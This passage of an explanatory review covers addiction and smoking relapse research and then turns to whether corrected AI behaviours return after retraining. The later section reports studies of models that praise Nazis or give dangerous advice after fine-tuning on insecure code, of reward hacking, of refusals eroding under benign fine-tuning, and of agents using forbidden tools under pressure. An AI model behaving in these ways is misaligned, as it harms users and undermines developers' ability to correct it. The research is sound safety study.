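Here y is the level of drinking on a scale centred on zero, a is the pressure of the moment, and b is lasting vulnerability. When b is zero or below, each value of a gives one level of drinking, so drinking rises smoothly with pressure. When b is 3, there are two stable levels of drinking for any pressure between −2 and 2. As pressure builds to 2, a person at the lower level stays there, with y rising only to −1. Above 2, the lower level disappears and drinking jumps to y = 2. Reducing the pressure slightly doesn't undo the jump, because the person returns to the lower level only when a falls below −2. This would explain why a minor event can bring on a severe relapse, and why stopping again is harder than starting was.

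These models fit some data remarkably well:

| Sample | Variation in later drinking explained by the catastrophe model | By an ordinary linear model |
|---|---|---|
| Inpatients, small sample | 58% | 19% |
| Outpatients, small sample | 83% | 14% |
| Project MATCH, a large alcohol trial | 77% | 2% |

The first two rows concern drinking over six months, and the third concerns the percentage of days abstinent over a year.

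The gap is less convincing than it looks because a more flexible curve can fit the same data better without doing better on the harder test of predicting outcomes for new patients. Better measurements can also make a large difference without new mathematics. *What predicts relapse?* explained most of the variation in six-month relapse using ordinary methods, helped by measurements taken within the previous two months. It measured a different outcome, so the percentages aren't directly comparable.

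The dynamic model as a whole is hard to test because so many factors can affect each other that it could explain almost any relapse. Specific claims within it can be tested, such as the prediction that people with high lasting risk should show more sudden changes than others under the same pressure. Interviews every two months would miss most of these changes, so researchers need records made in daily life.

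Another test of the model is whether clinicians can use it to match patients to treatments. Project MATCH compared three therapies in more than 1,700 people, and its main analyses supported only one of 16 predictions about matching. Using more flexible methods, Witkiewitz and colleagues later found support for two of the failed predictions. In one, frequent drinkers with little confidence did better with cognitive behavioural therapy than with a therapy aimed at motivation, while confident drinkers did better with the motivational therapy. Reanalysing failed predictions makes chance findings more likely, so this result needs confirming in a new trial.

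### Does relapse-prevention therapy work?

The first randomised trial, in 1978, assigned 40 problem drinkers in a veterans' hospital to skills training, a discussion group or the usual treatment. Those who had skills training spent fewer days drunk, drank less and had shorter drinking periods than the others.

Irvin and colleagues (1999) combined 26 studies of relapse-prevention therapy, with 9,504 participants. The effect on substance use was a correlation of 0.14, roughly equivalent to 57% of treated people doing well compared with 43% of untreated people. The effect on psychological and social functioning was much larger, at 0.48, or roughly 74% compared with 26%. The therapy was most effective for alcohol and for people who used several drugs. It was less effective for smoking and cocaine, though only three studies concerned cocaine.

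How effective relapse-prevention therapy appears depends heavily on the comparison group. Irvin and colleagues found larger effects when the comparison group was on a waiting list than when it received another active treatment. Kathleen Carroll's earlier review of 24 trials found the therapy consistently better than no treatment, but only about as good as other active treatments. In a 2019 meta-analysis of 30 trials, Magill, Ray and colleagues found that cognitive behavioural therapy for alcohol and drug problems clearly beat minimal treatment but did not outperform other specific therapies.

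Carroll suggested that the benefits might grow over time, as patients practise their new skills. Some trials show this, but Irvin and colleagues found the largest effects soon after treatment, so patients can't count on a delayed benefit. The evidence better supports Carroll's suggestion that the therapy makes relapses less severe even when it doesn't prevent them. A trial that counted any drink as relapse would miss this benefit.

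Results for smoking are worse. *Relapse prevention interventions for smoking cessation* (Livingstone-Banks, Norris and colleagues, 2019), a Cochrane review, found no worthwhile benefit from teaching people to recognise and cope with high-risk situations after they had quit with help. Taking varenicline for longer did help prevent relapse.

Reviewers also disagree about what counts as relapse-prevention therapy. Hendershot and colleagues describe one review that ranked it 35th out of 46 alcohol treatments, even though many of the top ten used some of its methods. The low rank is therefore weak evidence about how well those methods work, but the success of a broader treatment can't be credited to Marlatt's model.

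### Helping without the right list

The therapy could help even if Marlatt's list is a poor guide to the causes of relapse. Someone who learns to refuse a drink, leave a bar and phone a friend can use those skills whether the danger comes from an argument or a celebration. A plan for what to do after a lapse is useful whatever caused the lapse.

But the therapy may not work by teaching coping skills either. Litt and colleagues (2003) compared cognitive behavioural therapy, which included coping skills training, with a therapy focused on relationships, which did not. Patients with better coping skills had better results, but both groups improved their skills by about the same amount and did about equally well. Patients may learn to cope in any decent therapy, or improve for reasons the therapies share, such as regular attention from someone who expects them to succeed.

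Mindfulness-based relapse prevention focuses more on noticing cravings and bad moods without acting on them. Bowen and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned 286 people who had completed initial treatment to this therapy, standard relapse prevention or usual aftercare. Six months later, both relapse-prevention groups had a 54% lower risk of returning to drug use and a 59% lower risk of returning to heavy drinking than the usual-care group. The standard relapse-prevention group went longer before first using drugs than the mindfulness group. But at one year, the mindfulness group reported fewer days of drug use and less heavy drinking than either of the other groups.

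Grant and colleagues (2017) later pooled nine trials with 901 participants and found no clear difference in relapse between mindfulness-based relapse prevention and the comparison treatments. The odds ratio was 0.72 in favour of mindfulness, but plausible values ranged from 0.46, a large benefit, to 1.13, a slight disadvantage. The therapy slightly reduced craving and withdrawal symptoms. It is a reasonable choice for someone who likes the approach, but Bowen and colleagues' results probably overstate its advantage.

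Contingency management would reward Nadia for staying off heroin, perhaps with vouchers that rise in value the longer she abstains. It doesn't rely on a theory of high-risk situations. In a 2008 meta-analysis of psychological treatments for drug use, Dutra and colleagues estimated its effect at 0.58 standard deviations, compared with 0.32 for relapse-prevention therapy. Few of the trials compared the two directly, so differences between patients or comparison groups could explain some of the gap.

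People may go back to drugs when the rewards used in contingency management stop. Ginley and colleagues (2021) combined 23 trials that tested patients up to a year after treatment, using urine samples or similar evidence instead of patients' own reports. The odds of abstinence were still 1.22 times as high after contingency management as after the comparison treatments. If 30% of the comparison patients were abstinent, about 34% of those who had received rewards would be. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come while the rewards last, which is a reason to offer them for longer, or to use the months of abstinence to help Nadia find work and friends who don't use heroin.

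## What real-time records show about smoking lapses

Much of the evidence about what triggers relapse, including Marlatt's list, relies on people's memories. In the 1990s, researchers began having people record their moods and surroundings during the day on handheld computers, a method psychologists call ecological momentary assessment (EMA). EMA suits the study of smoking well because people who quit often lapse several times before they relapse.

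### Why remembered causes mislead

Suppose a smoker named Owen quits on a Monday, has a cigarette at a party that Friday, and is smoking a pack a day three weeks later. If a researcher then asks him about the party, he already knows that he relapsed. Kirchner (2008), in *Relapse Dynamics During Smoking Cessation*, points out that someone in this position may infer from the relapse that he must have been weak and felt guilty. Someone who had the same cigarette and then recovered may remember a minor slip. Comparing their memories would suggest that guilt leads to relapse, even if both had felt the same at the time.

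In 1997, the psychologist Saul Shiffman and his colleagues compared smokers' memories of their lapses with records made at the time. Kirchner cites their study as evidence that such memories are inaccurate. In *Truth and memory*, Wang, Shiffman and colleagues found that smokers both misremembered how many cigarettes they had smoked and rounded the number. Someone who smoked 17 might remember 18 and report 20. Smokers are unlikely to remember a passing mood more accurately than the number of cigarettes they smoked.

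### Why researchers need random prompts

Bolman, Verboon and colleagues, in *Predicting Smoking Lapses in the First Week of Quitting*, gave people a wristwatch that beeped at ten unpredictable times a day. At each beep, the participants wrote down their mood, craving, confidence and intention not to smoke, and whether they had smoked or been near someone smoking since the last beep. In other studies, people also report whenever they lapse or feel strongly tempted.

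The random prompts show what a person's life is like when nothing special is happening. Suppose Owen records ten lapses and answers 50 random prompts:

| | During lapses | At random moments |
|---|---|---|
| Stressed | 6 of 10 (60%) | 30 of 50 (60%) |
| Near other smokers | 7 of 10 (70%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |

Owen was stressed during most of his lapses, but he was stressed just as often the rest of the time, so these records show no link between stress and his lapses. They do show a link with being around other smokers, who were nearby far more often when he lapsed than at other times.

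Comparing Owen with himself also rules out explanations based on lasting differences between people, such as how dependent they are on nicotine. But it can't separate the effects of circumstances that occur together. If Owen meets smokers mainly on Friday nights, when he is also drinking, the alcohol could be responsible for his lapses.

Researchers can compare Owen's reports of temptation with random moments to see what makes him want a cigarette, and with his lapses to see what makes him give in.

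### Mood, surroundings and coping

In 1996, Shiffman and his colleagues published an analysis of first lapses that compared reports from the same smoker. According to Bolman and colleagues' summary of that analysis and a later study, people were more likely to lapse when other smokers were present, cigarettes were available and smoking was allowed. Bad moods also predicted lapses.

In *Negative Affect and Smoking Lapses* (2004), Shiffman and Waters studied the timing of those moods in 215 smokers. A stressful or miserable day did not make a lapse more likely the next day. On the day of a lapse, smokers' moods were worsening hours beforehand, but only before lapses they blamed on stress or a bad mood.

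This result partly supports people's own explanations for their lapses. The smokers recorded their worsening moods before they lapsed, so they had not simply invented them afterwards as an excuse. But the result supports a narrower claim than "stress causes relapse", because slow changes in stress had no visible effect and many lapses had nothing to do with mood.

Bolman and colleagues studied 49 people in their first week of quitting, 31 of whom lapsed, and found no clear effect of mood. People who reported low confidence at one prompt were more likely to have smoked by the next. Being near a smoker had the strongest link to lapsing, with odds almost nine times as high.

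Perski and colleagues found eight results on coping efforts such as resisting urges, and in seven of them these efforts were associated with fewer lapses. Kirchner cites a 2005 finding by Shiffman that coping worked less well when people were in a bad mood. These results don't prove that coping prevented lapses, because people who coped may have had weaker urges to begin with.

### What 61 studies show together

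Perski and colleagues reviewed 61 EMA studies, 19 of which reported results that could go into a meta-analysis. The last column below shows what a 5% risk of lapsing before the next report would become under each odds ratio.

| Reported by the smoker | Odds ratio for a lapse | Plausible range | A 5% risk becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cues, such as other smokers or available cigarettes | 4.53 | 2.02 to 10.16 | 19% |
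| Craving | 1.71 | 1.34 to 2.18 | 8% |
| Negative feelings, such as stress or sadness | 1.10 | 0.98 to 1.24 | 5.5% |

For cues, odds of 5 to 95 become about 23 to 95, which is a risk of about 19%.

Cues have by far the largest odds ratio, but the true figure is probably lower than 4.53. A few studies by one research team reported very large effects, and without them the odds ratio falls to 2.74, which would raise a 5% risk to about 13%. Small studies with weak results also seemed to be missing.

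The three odds ratios are hard to compare because the studies used different scales. Other smokers are either present or absent, whereas people often rate craving from 1 to 5 or 1 to 7. If the odds ratio of 1.71 for craving were the effect of a single point, a rise of three points would multiply the odds by about 5, slightly more than cues do. The ranking in the table therefore overstates the evidence that surroundings matter more than craving.

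The result for negative feelings was not statistically significant, although a second method of analysis gave 1.12 and was significant. There are several reasons why mood might matter more than this suggests:

- **Timing.** The typical gap between reports was four hours, but Perski and colleagues cite evidence that lapses can follow a cue within 11 minutes. If Owen has an argument at ten to five and smokes at five, his two o'clock report will show a good mood.
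- **Adjustment.** Most of the analyses adjusted for other factors, sometimes including craving. If an argument makes Owen crave a cigarette and the craving makes him smoke, adjusting for craving hides the effect of the argument.
- **Differences between people.** Stress might lead some people to smoke and have no effect on others, which would leave a small average.

Good moods are also hard to interpret. They were associated with more lapses in two of the three results that Perski and colleagues found, but *Examining Links Between Distinct Affective States and Tobacco Lapse* cites earlier studies in which good moods protected against lapses. Good moods may have opposite effects in different settings, such as a bar in the evening and home in the morning.

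Perski and colleagues had limited confidence in their estimates because of weaknesses in the studies. Almost no researchers had calculated in advance how many participants they needed, and most handled missing reports poorly. Participants typically answered about three quarters of their prompts. If Owen ignores his phone when he is drinking with friends, his missing reports will come disproportionately from his riskiest hours. In the studies used for the meta-analysis, researchers also relied on smokers to report their own lapses and did not check those reports with breath tests.

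### Trigger or opportunity?

About 57% of the results that Perski and colleagues collected linked a lapse to an earlier report. The rest linked it to a report made at the same time, so it's unclear which came first. In Bolman and colleagues' study, people reported their mood and confidence before the period in which they might lapse, but reported their company during that period. If Owen decides to smoke and then joins the smokers outside his office, he will record a lapse and nearby smokers, even though the smokers didn't trigger the lapse.

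Owen can't smoke without a cigarette, so lapses will be more common when cigarettes are available, even if the sight of a packet has no effect on him. He may also have bought the packet because he had already decided to smoke. In either case, the cigarettes let him smoke but aren't a cue that makes him want to.

Opportunity could also help explain why mood looks unimportant. Owen may be furious both on a train with no cigarettes and at home with a packet in the drawer, but he can lapse only at home. Averaging the two occasions understates the effect of anger when cigarettes are within reach. Perski and colleagues similarly suggest that opportunity may be vital whatever sets off the desire to smoke.

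Laboratory experiments are better evidence that cues themselves can provoke smoking, but the EMA studies show that cues and lapses also occur together in ordinary life. Owen has good reason to throw away his cigarettes whichever explanation is right, because he would then have to buy more before he could lapse.

### From one cigarette to relapse

*Smoking cessation supported by a smartphone app* cites a large study in which 22% of people who lapsed early were abstinent six months later, compared with 71% of those who didn't lapse early. The lapse itself need not have caused this difference, because heavily dependent smokers may be more likely both to lapse early and to relapse.

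Shadel, Martino and colleagues (2011) tested this with an experiment in *Lapse-induced Surges in Craving Influence Relapse in Adult Smokers*. After 63 smokers had abstained for 48 hours, the researchers randomly assigned them either to smoke two cigarettes of their favourite brand or to wait half an hour without smoking. They then followed everyone for 14 days and defined relapse as seven consecutive days of smoking.

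The people who had smoked relapsed at about twice the rate of the others (hazard ratio 2.12). The plausible range was 1.03 to 4.35, so the effect could be very small or very large. Surges in craving after the lapse explained part of the difference.

The best evidence that a lapse can help cause a relapse comes from people who smoked on a researcher's instructions. They had little reason to blame themselves, which suggests that a lapse can have this effect without self-blame. However, they may have taken the instruction as permission to smoke again, which wouldn't happen after an ordinary lapse.

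Marlatt thought that guilt and lost confidence after a lapse, known as the abstinence violation effect, drove people towards relapse. Shiffman, Hickcox and colleagues asked 105 people to record their reactions within minutes of a smoking lapse (*The Abstinence Violation Effect Following Smoking Lapses and Temptations*). People did feel guilty and discouraged after lapsing, and their mood and confidence fell. Under Marlatt's model, resisting a temptation should also have made them more confident, but it did not.

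Real-time records give much less support to the idea that this reaction leads to relapse. *Progression from a smoking lapse to relapse* (Shiffman and colleagues, 1996) followed 133 people for three months after a first lapse. Their confidence, self-blame and mood after the lapse generally did not predict relapse. People who felt like giving up their attempt to quit had a second lapse sooner, while those who took steps to get back on track were less likely to smoke again that day. People smoked again sooner after lapses triggered by stress than after lapses that came with food or alcohol. More dependent smokers also relapsed faster, but the amount smoked in the first lapse made no difference.

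Marlatt described a downward spiral, so a single lapse may not be enough to test his theory. Kirchner analysed reactions to repeated lapses in 203 smokers. Reactions to the first lapse again did not predict who relapsed. After later lapses, people with more confidence went longer before smoking again, and people whose moods got worse from one lapse to the next smoked again sooner. Both findings fit the theory. But people who blamed themselves more, or felt increasingly guilty, also went slightly longer before the next lapse, the opposite of what Marlatt predicted.

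Guilt may show that someone still cares about quitting. If so, a counsellor helping Owen after the party should focus less on relieving his guilt and more on whether he still thinks he can quit.

### Predicting a lapse

If lapses follow recognisable patterns, a phone could warn people before they lapse. An early attempt, *Using Intensive Longitudinal Data Collected via Mobile Phone to Detect Imminent Lapse*, drew on 4,005 reports from 92 people in their first week of quitting. Later researchers have used machine learning, in which a computer finds patterns in past reports and applies them to new ones.

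Researchers often score these predictions by their AUC, which is the chance that the computer gave a higher risk to a random report that came before a lapse than to a random report that didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

In *Supervised machine learning to predict smoking lapses from Ecological Momentary Assessments*, 38 people answered hourly questions for ten days, and the best general model had an AUC of 0.899. In *Optimising supervised machine learning algorithms predicting cigarette cravings and lapses*, Leppin, Brown and colleagues (2026) reanalysed data from 37 people in the same study and got a much lower median AUC of 0.659. The middle half of their results ranged from 0.514, barely better than guessing, to 0.809.

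One likely reason for the gap is that a model can score well across a group by identifying who lapses often. The fact that Owen lapses more than his neighbour isn't enough to work out when his phone should contact him. Leppin and colleagues scored predictions for each person separately, which is closer to what an app needs.

Prompting participants less often did not clearly make the predictions worse. The median AUC was 0.661 with 16 prompts a day and 0.704 with three. But with three prompts, the predictions were only about whether a lapse would happen at some point in the next several hours, which is less useful than a prediction for the next hour.

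False alarms are another difficulty. In the original study, 6.9% of reports recorded a lapse. Suppose an app catches 70% of these lapses and gives a false alarm for 30% of the other reports. For every 1,000 reports, it would send about 48 correct warnings and 279 false ones, so only about 15% of its warnings would come before a lapse. A false alarm does little harm if it is just a message, but Owen may stop reading the messages.

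### Sending help at the right moment

Imperfect predictions might still help. Hébert, Kendzor and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention for Smoking Cessation in Low-Income Adults*, randomly assigned 454 smokers to one of two apps and offered everyone free nicotine replacement. The new app, Smart-T, estimated the risk of a lapse whenever someone answered its questions, then sent a suitable message. When the risk was high, it suggested ways to cope and asked the person to use nicotine gum or a lozenge right away. The comparison app, QuitGuide, offered general advice and tools for tracking cravings.

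| Abstinent at 26 weeks, confirmed by breath test | Smart-T | QuitGuide |
|---|---|---|
| For the past 7 days | 16.4% | 10.0% |
| For the past 30 days | 14.7% | 9.2% |
| Since the quit date | 11.1% | 6.1% |

Only the first difference was statistically significant, but all three were similar in size and favoured Smart-T. About one more person in 16 was abstinent with Smart-T on the seven-day measure, a worthwhile gain for an automated app. The breath tests mattered because about twice as many people reported a week of abstinence as the tests confirmed.

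The trial doesn't show that timing made the difference. Both groups answered the same questions about their moods and surroundings, so answering them can't explain the result. But Smart-T sent a message after every set of answers, its messages had different content, and it encouraged people to use nicotine gum. To isolate timing, researchers could send one group Smart-T's messages at risky moments and another group the same messages at random times.

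Leppin and colleagues think that machine learning alone is unlikely to be enough and suggest combining it with simple rules. For example, an app could offer help whenever Owen reports being near other smokers. But if a craving can lead to smoking within 11 minutes, an app that asks only a few questions a day will often miss it.

Another app, Quit Sense, helps smokers learn which situations prompt them to smoke and offers support in those situations. *An automated online feasibility randomized controlled trial* tested it with 209 smokers, mainly to plan a larger trial. An app with a record that Owen usually smokes outside his office could contact him as he arrives, before he starts to crave a cigarette.

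## Do corrected behaviours return in retrained AI models?

Companies that build AI models often train them further to remove unwanted behaviour. Like doctors who treat addiction, they need to know whether the behaviour will come back and what might trigger it.

### Weights, prompts and fine-tuning

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. Its predictions depend on its weights, often billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers first pretrain the model on huge amounts of general text. They then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as helpful answers to questions. When people use the model, its weights normally stay fixed, and its answers vary with the prompt, the text it receives.

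Fine-tuning on a narrow task can have broad effects. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Jan Betley and others fine-tuned models to write computer code with security holes. The models also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. This is called emergent misalignment, and it is useful for studying correction because researchers know exactly which data taught the model to misbehave.

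If a company retrains a misbehaving model until it behaves well, the misbehaviour could still return in two ways. A prompt could bring it out without any change to the weights, which would mean the retraining never fully removed it. Or later fine-tuning for another purpose could change the weights in a way that revives it.

### A prompt that resembles the old data

To test the effect of prompts, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. They asked it eight open questions, such as how to make money quickly, and collected 100 answers to each, which another model judged. They asked each question both plainly and with instructions to format the answer like code, which made the prompt resemble the data that had taught the model to misbehave.

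After the model was fine-tuned on all 10,000 benign examples, at most about 0.1% of its answers to plain questions were misaligned, compared with 0.41% when the prompt resembled code. GPT-4o without any of this fine-tuning gave no misaligned answers. Dubiński and colleagues call this pattern conditional misalignment, meaning misbehaviour that appears only when a prompt shares features with the data the model first learned it from.

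The remaining effect was small. The researchers tested three separately trained copies of the model, and 0.41% is about ten of 2,400 answers. In the 2025 experiments, before any correction, code-like prompts had raised GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers from 20% to 65%. The later training therefore seems to have removed nearly all of the misbehaviour, even with the cue present. But the same pattern also appeared in GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1, and with a different set of benign conversations.

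Mixing good and bad examples in a single round of fine-tuning left far more behind:

| Fine-tuning | Model | Misaligned answers, plain questions | Misaligned answers, code-like prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code, then 10,000 benign examples | GPT-4o | about 0.1% or fewer | 0.41% |
| Mixture with 20% insecure code | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Mixture with 20% insecure code | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
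| Mixture with 90% insecure code | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Mixture with 90% insecure code | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

With the code-like prompt, GPT-4o misbehaved more than 50 times as often after training on the 20% mixture as after later correction. The alarming figures are therefore weak evidence about how well retraining works. They are more relevant to a company that unknowingly trains on a few bad examples among many good ones. This could easily happen because training sets combine data from many sources.

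A likely reason for the gap is that a model trained on a mixture of bad and benign examples can fit them all by behaving well in conversation and badly around code. When the benign examples come after the bad ones, nothing in the new data reinforces the bad behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on bad data causes both a general shift in behaviour and a shift tied to particular contexts, and that the usual remedies mostly reduce the general one.

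The cue can also be a topic rather than a format. In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of them for fish dishes containing something poisonous. The model then gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a remark about being bored on a fishing trip, and never to a matching remark that didn't mention fishing.

Correction after the fact can leave much more than 0.41%, however. Dubiński and colleagues cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues of models that had learned to reward hack, which means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in how the work is graded. The models had also become misaligned more generally. The researchers then gave them standard safety training, which rewards answers that people prefer, using prompts that resembled ordinary chats. Misalignment disappeared in chat-like tests. In tests where the models carried out tasks as agents,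 up to 70% of the original effect remained. (That is a share of the earlier misalignment, not a 70% rate of misbehaviour.)

These results suggest that correction works best in situations like those in which it was done, much as extinction in one room does not always carry over to another. GPT-4o may have kept so little misalignment because the behaviour came from one short round of fine-tuning, or because the questions were simple. The two studies differ in too many ways to tell.

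If testers know what taught a model to misbehave, they can test it with similar prompts, but often they won't know. Cues can also be hard to guess. Dubiński and colleagues tried to stop models from adopting a Hitler persona by adding to the training examples an instruction that made the odd answers seem appropriate. The models mostly didn't adopt the persona when the prompt contained no such instruction. But they sometimes did when it contained an instruction with the opposite meaning, or one that merely shared a few words with the original. The method was meant to prevent a bad behaviour rather than correct one, so this is only indirect evidence about retraining.

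### What remains after the output changes

Retraining could change what a model writes without removing what it learned. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small models on an artificial language, then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of its grammar rules. The models soon almost stopped using the other rules, but they could still interpret them in a prompt. That ability faded only after far more training.

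Luo and colleagues explain the gap by how weights move. Suppose the learning rate, η, sets the size of each training step. After t steps in the same direction, the weights have moved a distance proportional to ηt. If the steps go in random directions, the distance is proportional to η√t. Moving a given distance therefore takes a number of steps proportional to 1/η when the direction is constant and 1/η² when it is random.

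Training at three learning rates supported this explanation. The output changed according to the first rule, and the internal patterns faded according to the second. At one third of the learning rate, a model would take three times as long to stop using the old rules and nine times as long to lose the ability to interpret them.

The researchers also trained a model on English and French, then fine-tuned it on English alone. It stopped writing French well before step 100, but its internal processing of French began to deteriorate only after about then. If they put French back into the training data before that point, the model recovered it immediately. If they waited longer, the model relearned French much more slowly. Most of these models were small, and only some tests on larger ones showed the same gap. It is also a simpler change to stop writing French than to stop deceiving people.

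Similar evidence comes from unlearning, which is training meant to make a model forget particular content. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) built a classifier that uses a model's internal activity to detect whether the model has memorised a passage. Five unlearning methods changed a small test model's output, but the classifier remained perfectly accurate.

A surviving trace doesn't prove that the behaviour could return. Rupa and Andy removed most of the signal that their classifier relied on in one layer of another model, but the model still recited the memorised text, so the signal wasn't producing the recitation. Retraining is a more direct test because it shows whether the old behaviour comes back.

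### Harmless training that revives old answers

Content a model has unlearned can return after training on data that doesn't contain it. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) used a model trained on 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They made it unlearn ten of the authors, then fine-tuned it on one of two harmless sets of questions. One set covered other facts about the forgotten authors, such as their birthplaces, and the other asked for the full names of different authors.

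The second set was better at restoring the forgotten names, even though it never mentioned those authors. With one unlearning method, it restored names after a few training steps, while the first set restored none even after many steps. Similar wording therefore seems to matter more than a shared subject.

Earlier research had suggested that the subject of the training text mattered, but Yoon and colleagues found that its comparisons used unequal amounts of training. When they corrected for this, the advantage of relevant text mostly disappeared, and in one test even meaningless filler worked about as well. That test measured how closely answers matched the old wording, so a model might score higher just by writing normal sentences again. The experiment with names is more convincing because an answer counted only if it contained the author's full name.

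Yoon and colleagues also found that rephrasing the questions in many different ways before unlearning was a partial remedy. Their results concern facts, and a tendency to mislead people might not return in the same way.

Ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusal of harmful requests. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two models that usually refused such requests, each on 3,000 examples from a harmless set of everyday instructions. They compared examples chosen at random with examples chosen by gradient, a measure of how strongly training on an example would change the model's weights.

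| Examples used for fine-tuning | Harmful requests that succeeded, Qwen-2.5-7B | Harmful requests that succeeded, LLaMA-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| Moderate gradient | 5.8% | 4.9% |
| Random | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| High gradient | 18.4% | 15.1% |

The examples with high gradients often had very short answers, unlike the long ones these models normally give. Leaving out the high-gradient examples preserved most of the safety training, with little loss of performance on the new task. This is encouraging for companies that need to keep updating a model, because they can choose which examples to remove without knowing which dangerous behaviour might return.

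### From elasticity to newer accounts

Bach and colleagues built on *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which proposed the influential idea that fine-tuning is so easy to undo because models are elastic and tend to spring back towards their pretrained behaviour. In this theory, further training disturbs what a model learned from each dataset in inverse proportion to the dataset's size. If the pretraining dataset is 1,000 times larger than the safety dataset, the effects of the safety data should wear away about 1,000 times faster than those of the pretraining data.

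Ji and colleagues trained small models to write positive film reviews or give safe answers, then trained them to do the opposite. Models given more of the first training behaved better before the second round but worse after it. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining. However, the second round directly taught the opposite behaviour, so the experiments show how easily people can reverse a correction. They do not show that a model will drift back without such training. The researchers acknowledged that they had not tested their theory throughout pretraining and alignment.

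Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer a more general account. In its simplest form, for a single choice of the next word, their equation for the effect of one training step is:

change in S ∝ S(1 − S) × [D − S·C₊ + (1 − S)·C₋]

Here S is the probability of a good answer, and D measures how much the new training data favour good answers over bad ones. C₊ measures how concentrated the model's good answers are. It equals 1 if the model has only one good answer and is close to 0 if it has many equally likely ones. C₋ is the same measure for bad answers.

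If the new data favour neither kind of answer, D is 0 and C₊ and C₋ are both 0.5. The bracketed term is then −0.4 when S is 0.9, making good answers less likely, and +0.4 when S is 0.1, making them more likely. On this account, a very badly behaved model is also easy to shift, and training moves the model towards a balance between good and bad answers, which is not necessarily its pretrained state.

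The theory also predicts that good training leaves traces. Huang and colleagues report that after later training had weakened a model's good behaviour, the model relearned it faster than it had first learned it. They found this with safety training, emergent misalignment and the tone of a model's writing. A company may therefore need less training to restore a correction that has worn off than it needed to make it.

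*The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) reports experiments that repeatedly misaligned and realigned a model. Retraining did not simply reverse the earlier training, even when both used the same questions with the preferred answers swapped. Over several rounds, both kinds of training had less and less effect, until the model settled into a stable state. With one set of realignment data, that state was still quite unsafe.

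In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) at first found that about 40 examples of good financial advice were enough to realign a Qwen model, and that it stayed aligned when they tried to misalign it again. But the good answers in their data were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, they could misalign the model again, so the apparently lasting correction had depended largely on answer length. They studied only one model, but other researchers should check for the same problem before claiming that a correction is fragile or permanent.

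### Has the old behaviour returned, or has the model just changed?

Any further training can change a model, even one that was never corrected. To tell whether further training has undone a correction, researchers therefore need to compare the corrected model with a copy that received the same training but never had the correction.

In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) studied how models follow misleading hints, such as a user's remark that "I believe the answer is B". They used four methods to train two small models, Gemma and Llama, to give the same answer with and without the hint. They then fine-tuned the corrected models on harmless instructions, and did the same with the originals for comparison.

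The corrected Gemma models followed misleading hints more often after the harmless training and seemed to lose between 19% and 45% of their improvement, depending on the method. But the original Gemma model also followed hints more often. These invented figures show why that matters:

| Misleading hints followed | Before harmless training | After harmless training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60% | 68% |
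| Corrected model | 20% | 28% |

The correction initially lowered the rate by 40 percentage points. The corrected and original models' rates then both rose by 8 points, so the gap between them stayed at 40. Looking at the corrected model alone would suggest that it had lost a fifth of its improvement. When Gupta and colleagues subtracted the original model's rise, the loss on Gemma was too small to distinguish from zero for all four methods.

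The result for Llama is less clear. After the same subtraction, one method still seemed to lose about 16% of its improvement, though the uncertainty range included zero. Subtraction also assumes that harmless training should add the same number of points to both models. In the invented example, the corrected model's odds of following a hint rise by 56% and the original's by 42%, so measured by odds, some of the correction does seem to have worn off. With Llama, the choice of scale changed which of two methods appeared less durable.

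The correction was also incomplete before any further training. During correction, Gupta and colleagues had always placed the hint before the question. When the hint came at the end of the prompt instead, two of the methods prevented less than a tenth of the hint-following. The models had also become less likely to follow correct hints, so they had learned to give hints less weight rather than to judge whether they were right. An evaluation that used only wrong hints placed before the question would have missed both problems.

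### Pressure

Researchers have also tested whether pressure makes models misbehave. In *PropensityBench* (2025), models worked on tasks with a permitted tool and a forbidden one. Messages from simulated managers and other authorities gradually increased the pressure, for example with urgent deadlines or resource shortages. As pressure rose, models made fewer attempts with the permitted tool before turning to the forbidden one or giving up. Some models turned to the forbidden tool much earlier than others.

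*MemeEconomy* (2026) reports that all ten models it tested misbehaved more under simulated economic desperation than under normal conditions, by an average of 14.8 percentage points. If pressure made no difference, all ten would move in the same direction only about once in 500 times. The size of the effect varied considerably, with two smaller models changing by only 7 to 8 points.

*Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) distinguishes threatening messages from pressure that builds up during a task, as following the rules becomes slower, harder or impossible. For example, an agent might have to book a trip within a budget and find that every permitted option has sold out. Nobody has told it to hurry or break a rule, but it can no longer finish the task without breaking one. Tests that only add urgent wording to a prompt would miss this kind of pressure.

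These results show that pressure can bring out misbehaviour, but not that it revives behaviour that retraining had removed. To test that, researchers could teach a model a bad habit, remove it through retraining, and then put the model under the same pressure as a copy that had never learned the habit. If the retrained model misbehaved more than the copy, the old habit would be a likely reason, but if both misbehaved equally, the pressure alone would explain it.

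### Copying a teammate's cheat

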